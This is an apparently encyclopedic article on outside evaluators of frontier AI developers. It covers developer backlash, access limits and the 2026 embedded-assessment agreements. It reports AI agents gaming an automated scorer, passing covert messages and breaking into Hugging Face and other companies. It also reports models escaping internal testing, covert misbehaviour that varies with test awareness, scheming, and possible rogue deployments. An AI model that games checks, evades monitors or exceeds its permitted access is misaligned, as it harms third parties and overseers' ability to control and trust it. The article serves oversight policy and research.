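# Institutional backlash against external evaluators of frontier AI developers

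## Who evaluates frontier AI developers, and on what terms

A frontier AI developer is a company whose general-purpose AI models are at or near the best available. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are the usual examples. These companies test their own models and publish much of what they find, but they also sell the models, and few outsiders accept their safety claims on trust. Over the past few years, the companies have let external evaluators do some of the checking. An external evaluator is any organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices.

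Evaluators mostly work with the developer's consent, on terms the developer can tighten if it dislikes the scrutiny. The developer and its allies can also attack the evaluator's methods or character, or press for easier standards. Such a response is backlash if it reduces the scrutiny, or its effect, without answering what the evaluator found. Credit rating agencies, drug regulators and researchers who study social media have all faced such backlash.

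### The evaluators

Nonprofits and small research labs do the best-known evaluation work. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies how much AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) can do, and whether their developers could stop them if something went wrong. Apollo Research, in London, specialises in tests for deception. Transluce, in San Francisco, builds tools for examining how models behave.

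The British and American governments have their own testers. Britain's AI Security Institute has examined models from several developers before release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST says the center has done more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that remain unreleased. Developers frequently give the center versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that its staff can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide.

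Academics usually have less to work with. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford University, scores developers on how much they disclose about their models, a question that a researcher can largely answer from outside. Most outside assessment is like this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that it relies on public information and on products anyone can use, which rarely show whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. (Several of the paper's many co-authors work for evaluators, which would gain from the wider auditing it recommends.)

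Some evaluators are commercial testers that work for clients, such as the defence contractor Booz Allen and the security company Irregular. Outside testers can themselves cause trouble. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) relays a report that Irregular made an error in setting up a cybersecurity test, which gave Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 unintended access to the internet, where it broke into another company's systems.

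### Testing a model, auditing a company, investigating an incident

In a model test, the evaluator gives a model tasks and measures the results, such as how often it breaks into a practice network. The finding applies to that model in that set-up.

An audit also examines the company. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as a third party rigorously verifying a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". They want more than model tests because risk also comes from the hardware, the surrounding software and the way a company makes decisions. A test of the released product would miss any harm done inside the company by a model that no customer ever uses.

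An incident investigation works backwards from something that has already gone wrong. METR has argued that developers should log cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions and open the most serious ones to a deeper inquiry into what drove the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The evidence consists of transcripts, server logs and staff recollections.

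Auditors and investigators depend much more on a developer's goodwill than testers do, because they can do little without the developer's records, while a tester can do a lot with an ordinary customer account.

### What the developer controls

When evaluation is voluntary, the developer writes the contract. Brundage and colleagues report that these contracts are custom, that the public rarely sees their terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

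A developer controls who evaluates its models. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), and it had no obligation to submit it. No agreed list of qualified evaluators exists. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies, while the companies and safety researchers answer that the field has always been small.

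The developer also decides what the evaluator sees. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR how Anthropic had judged the danger of its models acting against the company's intentions. They worked solely from the company's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

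Timing and duration matter because an evaluator who receives a model a few days before launch may find a problem but not have time to establish how serious it is.

Commercial testers charge for their work, so a developer that hires one is paying its own evaluator. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all financial relationships, and they call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

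A developer can have honest reasons for using any of these controls. Details of how it trains a model are trade secrets, and some security information would help an attacker. But outsiders may be unable to tell a restriction made for those reasons from one made to avoid embarrassment.

### How the matter came to a head in 2026

For several years, outside evaluators mostly tested near-final models shortly before release. METR grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI launched it in March 2023. Under some later arrangements, METR had to submit its evaluation reports to the company for approval.

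METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) departed from that pattern. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the text a model produces as it works through a problem). They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on which non-public information it could disclose, and then published a joint report that did not need the companies' approval. The joint report concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly could have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it hard to shut down.

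The four companies took part on terms that let any of them withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR also says that its need for good working relationships affected both the design of the exercise and its judgement calls, such as how hard to push back on redactions. All four companies stayed in, so the option to withdraw did no visible damage this time. But if a future report under the same terms covered three companies, readers could not tell whether a fourth had left.

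The next case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a known flaw. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents looking for ways to cheat discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared software repository. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models.

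OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report on OpenAI's corporate restructuring that relies heavily on the company's own disclosures, reports that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". It also reports that the company's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these tests, and that OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were behind the attack. By then, Hugging Face had gone public and called in law enforcement.

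After that, a report from OpenAI alone would have persuaded few people. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI said it had engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, and had worked with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, on an outside assessment of how the models behaved. It attributed the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. Ordinary pre-release testing would probably not have covered that prototype.

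METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood had spent six days at OpenAI, and they had about 1,300 transcripts to work from. Nearly every control described above appears in their account:

- OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July.
- The scope left out the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned remedies.
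- OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR could always describe the scope and terms of the work in outline.
- METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

Because of these limits, the investigation did not cover why OpenAI had not stopped the agents sooner, which was what many outsiders most wanted to know. Within its scope, though, it seems to have been a real investigation. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, first after the team questioned how the company had put together the data and then after it noted that the data were incomplete. On the second return, the team received a fuller set of transcripts. Its findings also differed from OpenAI's first account, which The Decoder had summarised as agents breaking in to steal the answers to a test. METR concluded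 that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

METR knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. It acknowledges that this affected its choices in drafting the report and negotiating redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, soon cited the incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as one of two reasons to slow AI development, the other being AI's growing role in building its own successors. The first step of his plan was for every frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". An embedded evaluator's staff work inside the developer, with access to some of its internal systems and people. Under his plan, they would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments,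 report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Anthropic promised evaluators the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without its editorial control. The essay came out on 12 September, the same week that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

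Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that AI development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That is much less specific than a promise to give evaluators access. Curi describes OpenAI's concrete offer that week as a voluntary scheme for reporting incidents publicly, with outside auditors for the more complex cases.

On 29 September President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists its main elements: internal controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models, staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, third-party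 assessment, and an independent board committee to review progress. In Anthropic's paraphrase, the signatories pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators".

Duball found the assessment requirements broad and saw no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". He also told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Policing each other is close to the opposite of external evaluation, which suggests that the president and the signatories understood the agreement somewhat differently.

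The first arrangements followed within weeks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access, and named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

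### What the law requires

The law requires very little external evaluation. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and to report serious incidents. It does not require them to use outside evaluators, although the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Companies may also sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to using independent evaluators as well as testing models themselves, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator.

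In the United States, the clearest duties come from a state law, California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, and disclose the extent to which they used third-party evaluators. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Not For Private Gain points to the effect on OpenAI, which has two safety frameworks. The older one, its Preparedness Framework, provides for work with third parties on evaluations and stress tests of safeguards. The other, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy SB 53 and the European code and can be penalized for breaking, states only that the company "may solicit and obtain input" from outside.

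Duball reports that at the federal level, Trump continues to oppose legislation and Congress is at an impasse. The administration has a framework for vetting models before release, but participation is voluntary, and the White House told Forlini that it had no plans to make the details public (*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Amodei has since proposed a federal law with five elements, including testing and auditing requirements and a duty to admit embedded evaluators (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

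## What counts as backlash and what counts as a fair objection

A company that objects to an evaluator's report may be right. Evaluators sometimes misread data, and publishing some of what they learn would help criminals or competitors. The term "backlash" is therefore useful only if it doesn't cover every complaint a developer makes.

### The definition and its limits

Backlash is a response by an evaluated organisation or its allies that reduces scrutiny or its effect without answering the finding. This definition leaves out motive because outsiders can rarely establish it, and because an executive may sincerely think an evaluator incompetent while doing nothing to show that the finding is wrong. It also helps to judge each act separately. A company that publishes a careful rebuttal and then cancels the evaluator's account has answered the finding, but the cancellation is still backlash.

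A factual correction differs from backlash because it gives the evaluator information that bears on whether the finding is true. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) contains several examples. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on its own against people's wishes. METR at first found a significant gap in the company's evidence on whether its training tasks rewarded power-seeking. Anthropic then supplied further scan results and details of a human review, and METR reclassified the gap as minor. METR dropped another criticism after a similar exchange.

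Anthropic told METR that an experiment testing how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults. Correction should work this way, though readers have to trust METR's account of much of it because the evidence that changed its mind stayed private. Brundage and colleagues want audits to give companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors, with safeguards against influence on the conclusions.

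Protecting dangerous or secret information need not be backlash either, because the need for secrecy can exist whatever the evaluator found. In March, METR (2026) described an exercise where an outside tester looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents. Anthropic received the full report, while some METR staff received a redacted version. The tester had found new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had patched only some of them, so there was an obvious case for secrecy.

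Refusing to cooperate with evaluators is also not backlash in itself. A company that has never admitted outside evaluators may deserve criticism for secrecy, but it is not reacting to anything they found. Anthropic's decision in September 2026 not to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute reduced scrutiny. It would count as backlash if the company was reacting to something the institute had found or seemed likely to find, but the refusal alone does not show that.

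### Four tests, and how each one fails

The most direct test is whether the response addresses the finding. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model broke into a practice network in 30 of 100 attempts. If the company shows from the logs that 12 of those successes came from a badly configured server, it has addressed the finding, and the evaluator should correct the figure. Pointing out that the evaluator's main donor dislikes AI companies would not address the finding.

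Whether a company addresses the finding is an imperfect test of whether its objection is fair. A company can write at length about a finding without addressing what matters in it, for instance by listing trivial faults. It can also propose a different measure on which it does better, which may or may not be an evasion. The maker of COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, answered a charge of racial bias with another definition of fairness, which had serious defenders. The test would also wrongly count it as backlash when a company removes a dangerous recipe from a report, because doing so does not address the finding at all.

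One test of an objection is whether the company would have raised it against a favourable finding. A developer that quotes a benchmark in its launch announcement in March, then calls the same benchmark meaningless after a bad score in June, needs to explain the change. Outsiders seldom get such a clear comparison, however, and a company can have good reasons to object more often to unfavourable reports. Those are mostly the reports that contain dangerous details. If an evaluator finds that a model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, the report has no instructions to remove. Another weakness of the test is that a company that blocks every report, good or bad, passes it easily.

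A restriction should also be no wider than the reason given for it. The cuts to METR's public evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 seem to have been narrow. Lucas Sato of METR said they covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said they didn't affect the conclusions or the tone.

This test fails when the stated reason is very broad. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The assessment covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and almost any informative fact on that subject might help a rival. Anthropic could therefore remove most of the best evidence without going beyond its stated reason. It did let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk and a table of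 the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

In its reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports, METR considers how much text was redacted and why. It also considers whether the redaction reasonably balances the company's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency, and whether the missing text matters to any of METR's disagreements with the company. A one-sentence redaction could fail both tests if that sentence held the main result.

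It is much easier to tell a fair objection from backlash when someone outside the company can check the company's reason. METR read all five passages that Anthropic removed from the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property. METR found that one of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that removing the fifth, which Anthropic did for "public safety reasons", also protected the company's own operational security. METR judged that publishing any of the five would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself.

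That is a useful check, but METR relies on Anthropic for access, so it is not a disinterested judge of Anthropic's secrets. Some reasons for secrecy are also hard to check safely, so a company with a good reason may be unable to prove it. For example, each additional person who reads a list of unpatched vulnerabilities could leak it.

### Two harder cases

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model's safety filter failed in 40 of 50 attempts to get help with growing a dangerous virus, and quotes the wording that got past it. The company removes the whole passage, citing biosecurity, which also spares it bad press.

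Publishing the wording would be reckless, but redacting the failure rate as well seems to go further than biosecurity requires, since that figure looks merely embarrassing. The company can fairly reply that, until it repairs the filter, publishing an 80% failure rate would attract people with bad intentions to the model. The company could sensibly withhold the wording indefinitely and the failure rate until the repair, with an outside biosecurity expert confirming both the danger and the date. The redaction also benefits the company's reputation, but that does not make it backlash if the biosecurity reason would have been enough on its own.

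The other case involves a company that never objects to anything. It answers the evaluator's questions within the hour, provides desks and free computing, and invites the evaluator's staff to research seminars. It also suggests interesting topics to study, but none of them concerns the company's weakest safeguards. After two years, the evaluator has stopped asking about those safeguards.

This company passes every test above because the tests apply to objections, and it has made none. It may have intended this result or may only have been trying to help, but the result is a mild form of capture, in which an evaluator bends towards the interests of those it judges. Detecting it would require examining the evaluator's choice of questions, or comparing its work with that of an evaluator that has no friendly relationship with the company. The company's response to its first very bad report would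 also be informative.

### The dependence argument

Friendliness of this kind would matter less if evaluators had nothing to lose. The usual argument that they do has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Access is voluntary.
2. Future access depends on good relations with the company.
3. Evaluators need access.
4. So evaluators are under pressure to soften their findings.

The first premise is mostly true today. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

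The best objection is that the law has begun to change this. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois enacted a law in July 2026, SB 315, requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California's SB 813, passed in September, creates an official designation for evaluators but does not require any developer to use one. Still, requiring a developer to have an auditor does not require it to keep a particular one. If the developer chooses the auditor, it can replace a frank one with a more lenient one, much as bond issuers shop for favorable ratings.

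The second premise is more doubtful, because companies have reasons to want frank reports. Brundage and colleagues argue that credible audits can win over hesitant business and government customers, help a company defend itself in court, and reveal problems before they become expensive. An evaluator known for leniency can provide few of these benefits.

Anthropic's recent record supports the objection. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR said Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. It criticised the small staff survey Anthropic relied on and noted that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR employee-like access.

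In November, METR said in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

These cases show that a company can tolerate pointed criticism, but they are a limited test. In both reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. Neither review gave the company a reason to cancel a profitable product, and a company might react less favorably to one that did. METR is also unusually well known, so dropping it would attract attention that dropping a smaller evaluator might not.

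The third premise is weakest for model testers, who can work from ordinary accounts, and strongest for auditors and investigators. Losing a client would also hurt METR, which relies on donations, less than it would hurt a commercial tester. But Anthropic itself says evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the companies they evaluate, and an organisation that mainly does high-access assessments seems to depend on them operationally in at least one important way.

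Even if all three premises hold, one can object that softening is risky too. An evaluator's main product is its judgement, and readers who catch it being lenient will stop believing it. Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, makes a related argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, Cotra argues, outsiders can tell which ones are competent and hard-hitting, and companies will find it harder to get away with using overly friendly ones.

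Readers cannot easily detect an omission. METR says that in its joint report on four developers, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. It says it also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is normal editing, but avoiding comparisons is a larger concession because readers might reasonably want to know which company is the least safe. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing these choices. Its account is good evidence that the pressure exists, but much weaker evidence that the pressure has distorted any important finding.

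### An illustration: what frankness costs

A simple model shows what the pressure depends on. All the numbers are invented.

Let V be the value to an evaluator of one year's access starting now, and let d be the discount factor, so that a year's access starting n years from now is worth dⁿV to the evaluator today. Let q be the probability that a frank report ends the access permanently. Assume a softened report never does.

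The value of all future access, starting next year, is dV + d²V + d³V + ..., which adds up to dV/(1−d). A frank report puts all of it at risk with probability q, so its expected cost is:

q·dV/(1−d)

If V = 1, d = 0.8 and q = 0.1, future access is worth 0.8/0.2, or 4 years of access at today's value. An evaluator who is frank can expect to lose a tenth of that, or 0.4 of a year's access.

That is the loss from one frank report. An evaluator that intends to be frank every year takes the risk each year, so its future access is worth only 0.72/(1−0.72), or about 2.6 years. This reduces the value of its future access by about 1.4 years, more than three times the loss from a single report.

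Different reforms act on different parts of the formula:

| Reform | What changes | Cost of one frank report |
|---|---|---|
| No reform | Nothing | 0.40 |
| The company must publicly explain dropping an evaluator, which halves the risk | q falls to 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Other sources supply half of what the evaluator needs | V falls to 0.5 | 0.20 |
| The contract guarantees access for the next two years | Losses start in the third year | 0.26 |
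| The evaluator must rotate out after next year anyway | Only one year is at stake | 0.08 |
| The law guarantees this evaluator's access | q falls to 0 | 0 |

Rotation looks very effective here, but the formula doesn't account for its drawbacks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that rotation reduces continuity and that new evaluators have to learn each developer's systems from the beginning.

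Paying evaluators from a common fund would lower V for commercial testers, who would no longer lose a fee along with their access. It would do less for METR, which has no such fee to lose. Secure long-term funding could even increase an evaluator's loss from being frank. If it led the evaluator to plan further ahead, raising d from 0.8 to 0.9, that loss would rise from 0.4 to 0.9.

Publishing the evidence makes it riskier for an evaluator to soften a report. Suppose readers would discover the softening with probability p, and the evaluator would then lose credibility worth C. A purely self-interested evaluator would soften the report whenever pC was less than what it would lose by being frank. If that loss is 0.4 and p is 0.1, C has to exceed 4, the value of all the evaluator's future access, before frankness is the better choice. If fuller publication raises p to 0.4, C only has to exceed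 1.

Real evaluators are not purely self-interested, and many took up the work because they worry about AI. The model measures the temptation they face but does not estimate how many give in to it.

### Pressure without a threat

An evaluator's choices depend on its own estimate of the risk, q. The company may have no intention of ending access, making the true q 0.02. But if the evaluator believes q is 0.3, it will act as though a frank report would lose it 1.2 years of access. It might come to believe this after seeing a company drop another evaluator, or after one cool reply to a draft.

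Legal risk, like the risk of losing access, can discourage evaluators from being frank. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk both, which has led to calls for a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that evaluators may narrow their tests or soften their conclusions because of legal risk that is only perceived. A company that does not want to sue could easily remove much of that fear by saying so in the contract.

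An evaluator may worry about companies other than the one it is evaluating. While drafting its Hugging Face report, METR worried about how other companies would react, and no threat from OpenAI was needed to cause that worry.

An evaluator that expects trouble from a company can leave out a test or a sentence before the company sees a draft. This is not backlash as defined above, because the company has not responded to anything. But it means that a lack of open disputes is weak evidence that the evaluator is free to say what it thinks.

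## Limits on what evaluators may see

Evaluators can report only what their access lets them find. If one evaluator sees only a model's answers and another also sees its reasoning and training records, they can reach different conclusions even if both are careful and honest.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat access to the model, information about it and time to study it as separate matters. With black-box access, evaluators send the model requests and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of its internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets evaluators study all its internal activity and retrain it. Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels:

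| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Researchers believe their proposed levels of evaluator access match three standards in the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. They designed the scale for tests of dangerous capabilities, so it fits less well when an auditor needs to interview staff or study how a company uses its own models.

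### What each kind of access adds

An evaluator with an ordinary account can prove that a released model will do something harmful by getting it to do so. Proving that the model can't do it is much harder, because the model may refuse a request that it could easily fulfil, and usage limits may keep the sample small. Since the model has been released, the public also already has access to any dangerous ability it has.

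Testing before release solves the delay but not the other problems. In June, before Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based that judgement partly on trends from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

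Developers can also supply a version of the model with fewer safeguards, as they often do for US government testers. Without this version, if the model does not help with a cyberattack, an evaluator cannot tell whether it is unable to help or its safeguards blocked the request.

A model's chain of thought may show whether it failed a task deliberately or for lack of ability. It may also include speculation that the task is a test, which makes good behaviour less reassuring. Apollo Research found that a model called Argon misbehaved much less than its predecessors but sometimes addressed its testers, writing "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought".

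Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. When researchers removed reasoning about being tested from the traces of OpenAI's o3, the model's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Someone who could only query the model could not have run this experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning.

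A model's written output doesn't always show whether it has recognized a test. Anthropic probed the internal activity of its model Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. An outside evaluator would need white-box access to check for unspoken awareness.

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training. Suppose a model starts gaming its training in the second month and looks well behaved by the fourth. Training may have removed the tendency or taught the model to hide it, and the final version could look the same either way. An evaluator with access to the checkpoints can at least see that the tendency existed. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes this argument about scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo is very uncertain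 whether scheming is easier to catch during training, and says no one has yet seen it emerge outside experiments. It also hopes to carry out training-run assessments itself. But even a modest chance that the evidence disappears before release seems a good reason to look earlier.

To find out why a model changed, an evaluator needs the training data and a record of what the developer did during the run. The data can help show whether the cause is one faulty dataset or a pressure spread across hundreds of training tasks, which is harder to fix. The record would show whether the developer responded to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning. After several rounds of this, clean transcripts would prove little, and an evaluator without the record would not know it.

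Internal documents let an evaluator check whether a company's conclusions follow from its evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned Anthropic's February risk report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Documents are less useful for checking whether staff do what the documents describe.

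Conversations with staff can help evaluators find gaps in what they have been shown. Employees "tell you what you're missing", Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was off for a week. The evaluator could then ask for the logs, so as not to rely on one person's recollection.

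### Why testing the final version comes too late

Some of the worst risks can arise before a model's final version exists. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could start a rogue deployment inside the company or try to corrupt its successor. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, and that Anthropic's models also escaped such testing and hacked companies.

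OpenAI has reported that one of its models behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI found the problem during limited, monitored internal use of the model, which was built to work alone for very long periods and disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. The company paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. An outsider running the old tests would presumably have missed the behaviour too, and would have needed records of internal use to find it.

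The British government's testers at UK AISI have suggested testing models at intervals, such as when a model in training first beats the previous best or a released model gets new tools.

Evaluators who get access before release often have only days to test a model. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In September 2026, Apollo tested a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for three days and could see its reasoning on only two of those days.

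Short testing periods weaken reassuring results the most. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model sabotages one task in every 1,000, and an evaluator has three days, enough time to run 300. The chance of seeing no sabotage is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. With 3,000 tasks, it falls to about 5%. More computing power would allow more tasks in those three days, but people would still need time to read the transcripts, notice that a tool was broken and run the test again. Extra time can also help the developer, since a rushed evaluator may mistake the result of a flawed test for evidence of a dangerous ability.

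### What the 2026 agreements allow

The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Altman pledged employee-like access at OpenAI on the same day that Amodei called for it. "Employee-like" is vague, since employees of large companies can't see everything either, though Anthropic tied it to the access its own risk-assessment teams have.

The agreements that followed differ considerably:

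| Evaluator | People and time | Materials | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools and systems, non-public data | Risk assessments, starting with how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Whether models try to subvert their developers |
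| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), then a test of its monitors |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected internal tests, past transcripts, safety documents | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
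| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded researchers | Model internals | Monitoring and debugging training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic seems to have nearly kept its promise, at least for METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the team company equipment and office space. The Japanese journalist Akinai (2026) writes that the team had almost the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

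OpenAI says in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests during the pilot. If OpenAI refuses a request, Transluce can appeal to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined, which should help readers judge the final report even if OpenAI declines a lot.

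METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within the selected training run and the agreed materials. Apollo can talk freely only with employees on an approved list. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to interview employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

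Of the four evaluators, Goodfire is the least like an outside check. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer. But it also has the deepest technical access, since it is the only one of the four whose announced task centres on model internals.

OpenAI answered the criticism by telling NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said OpenAI was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. But the accord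 asked for much less than Altman had promised, and OpenAI has not so far kept his promise. It has still done more than the law required, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

### Apollo's narrowed pilot

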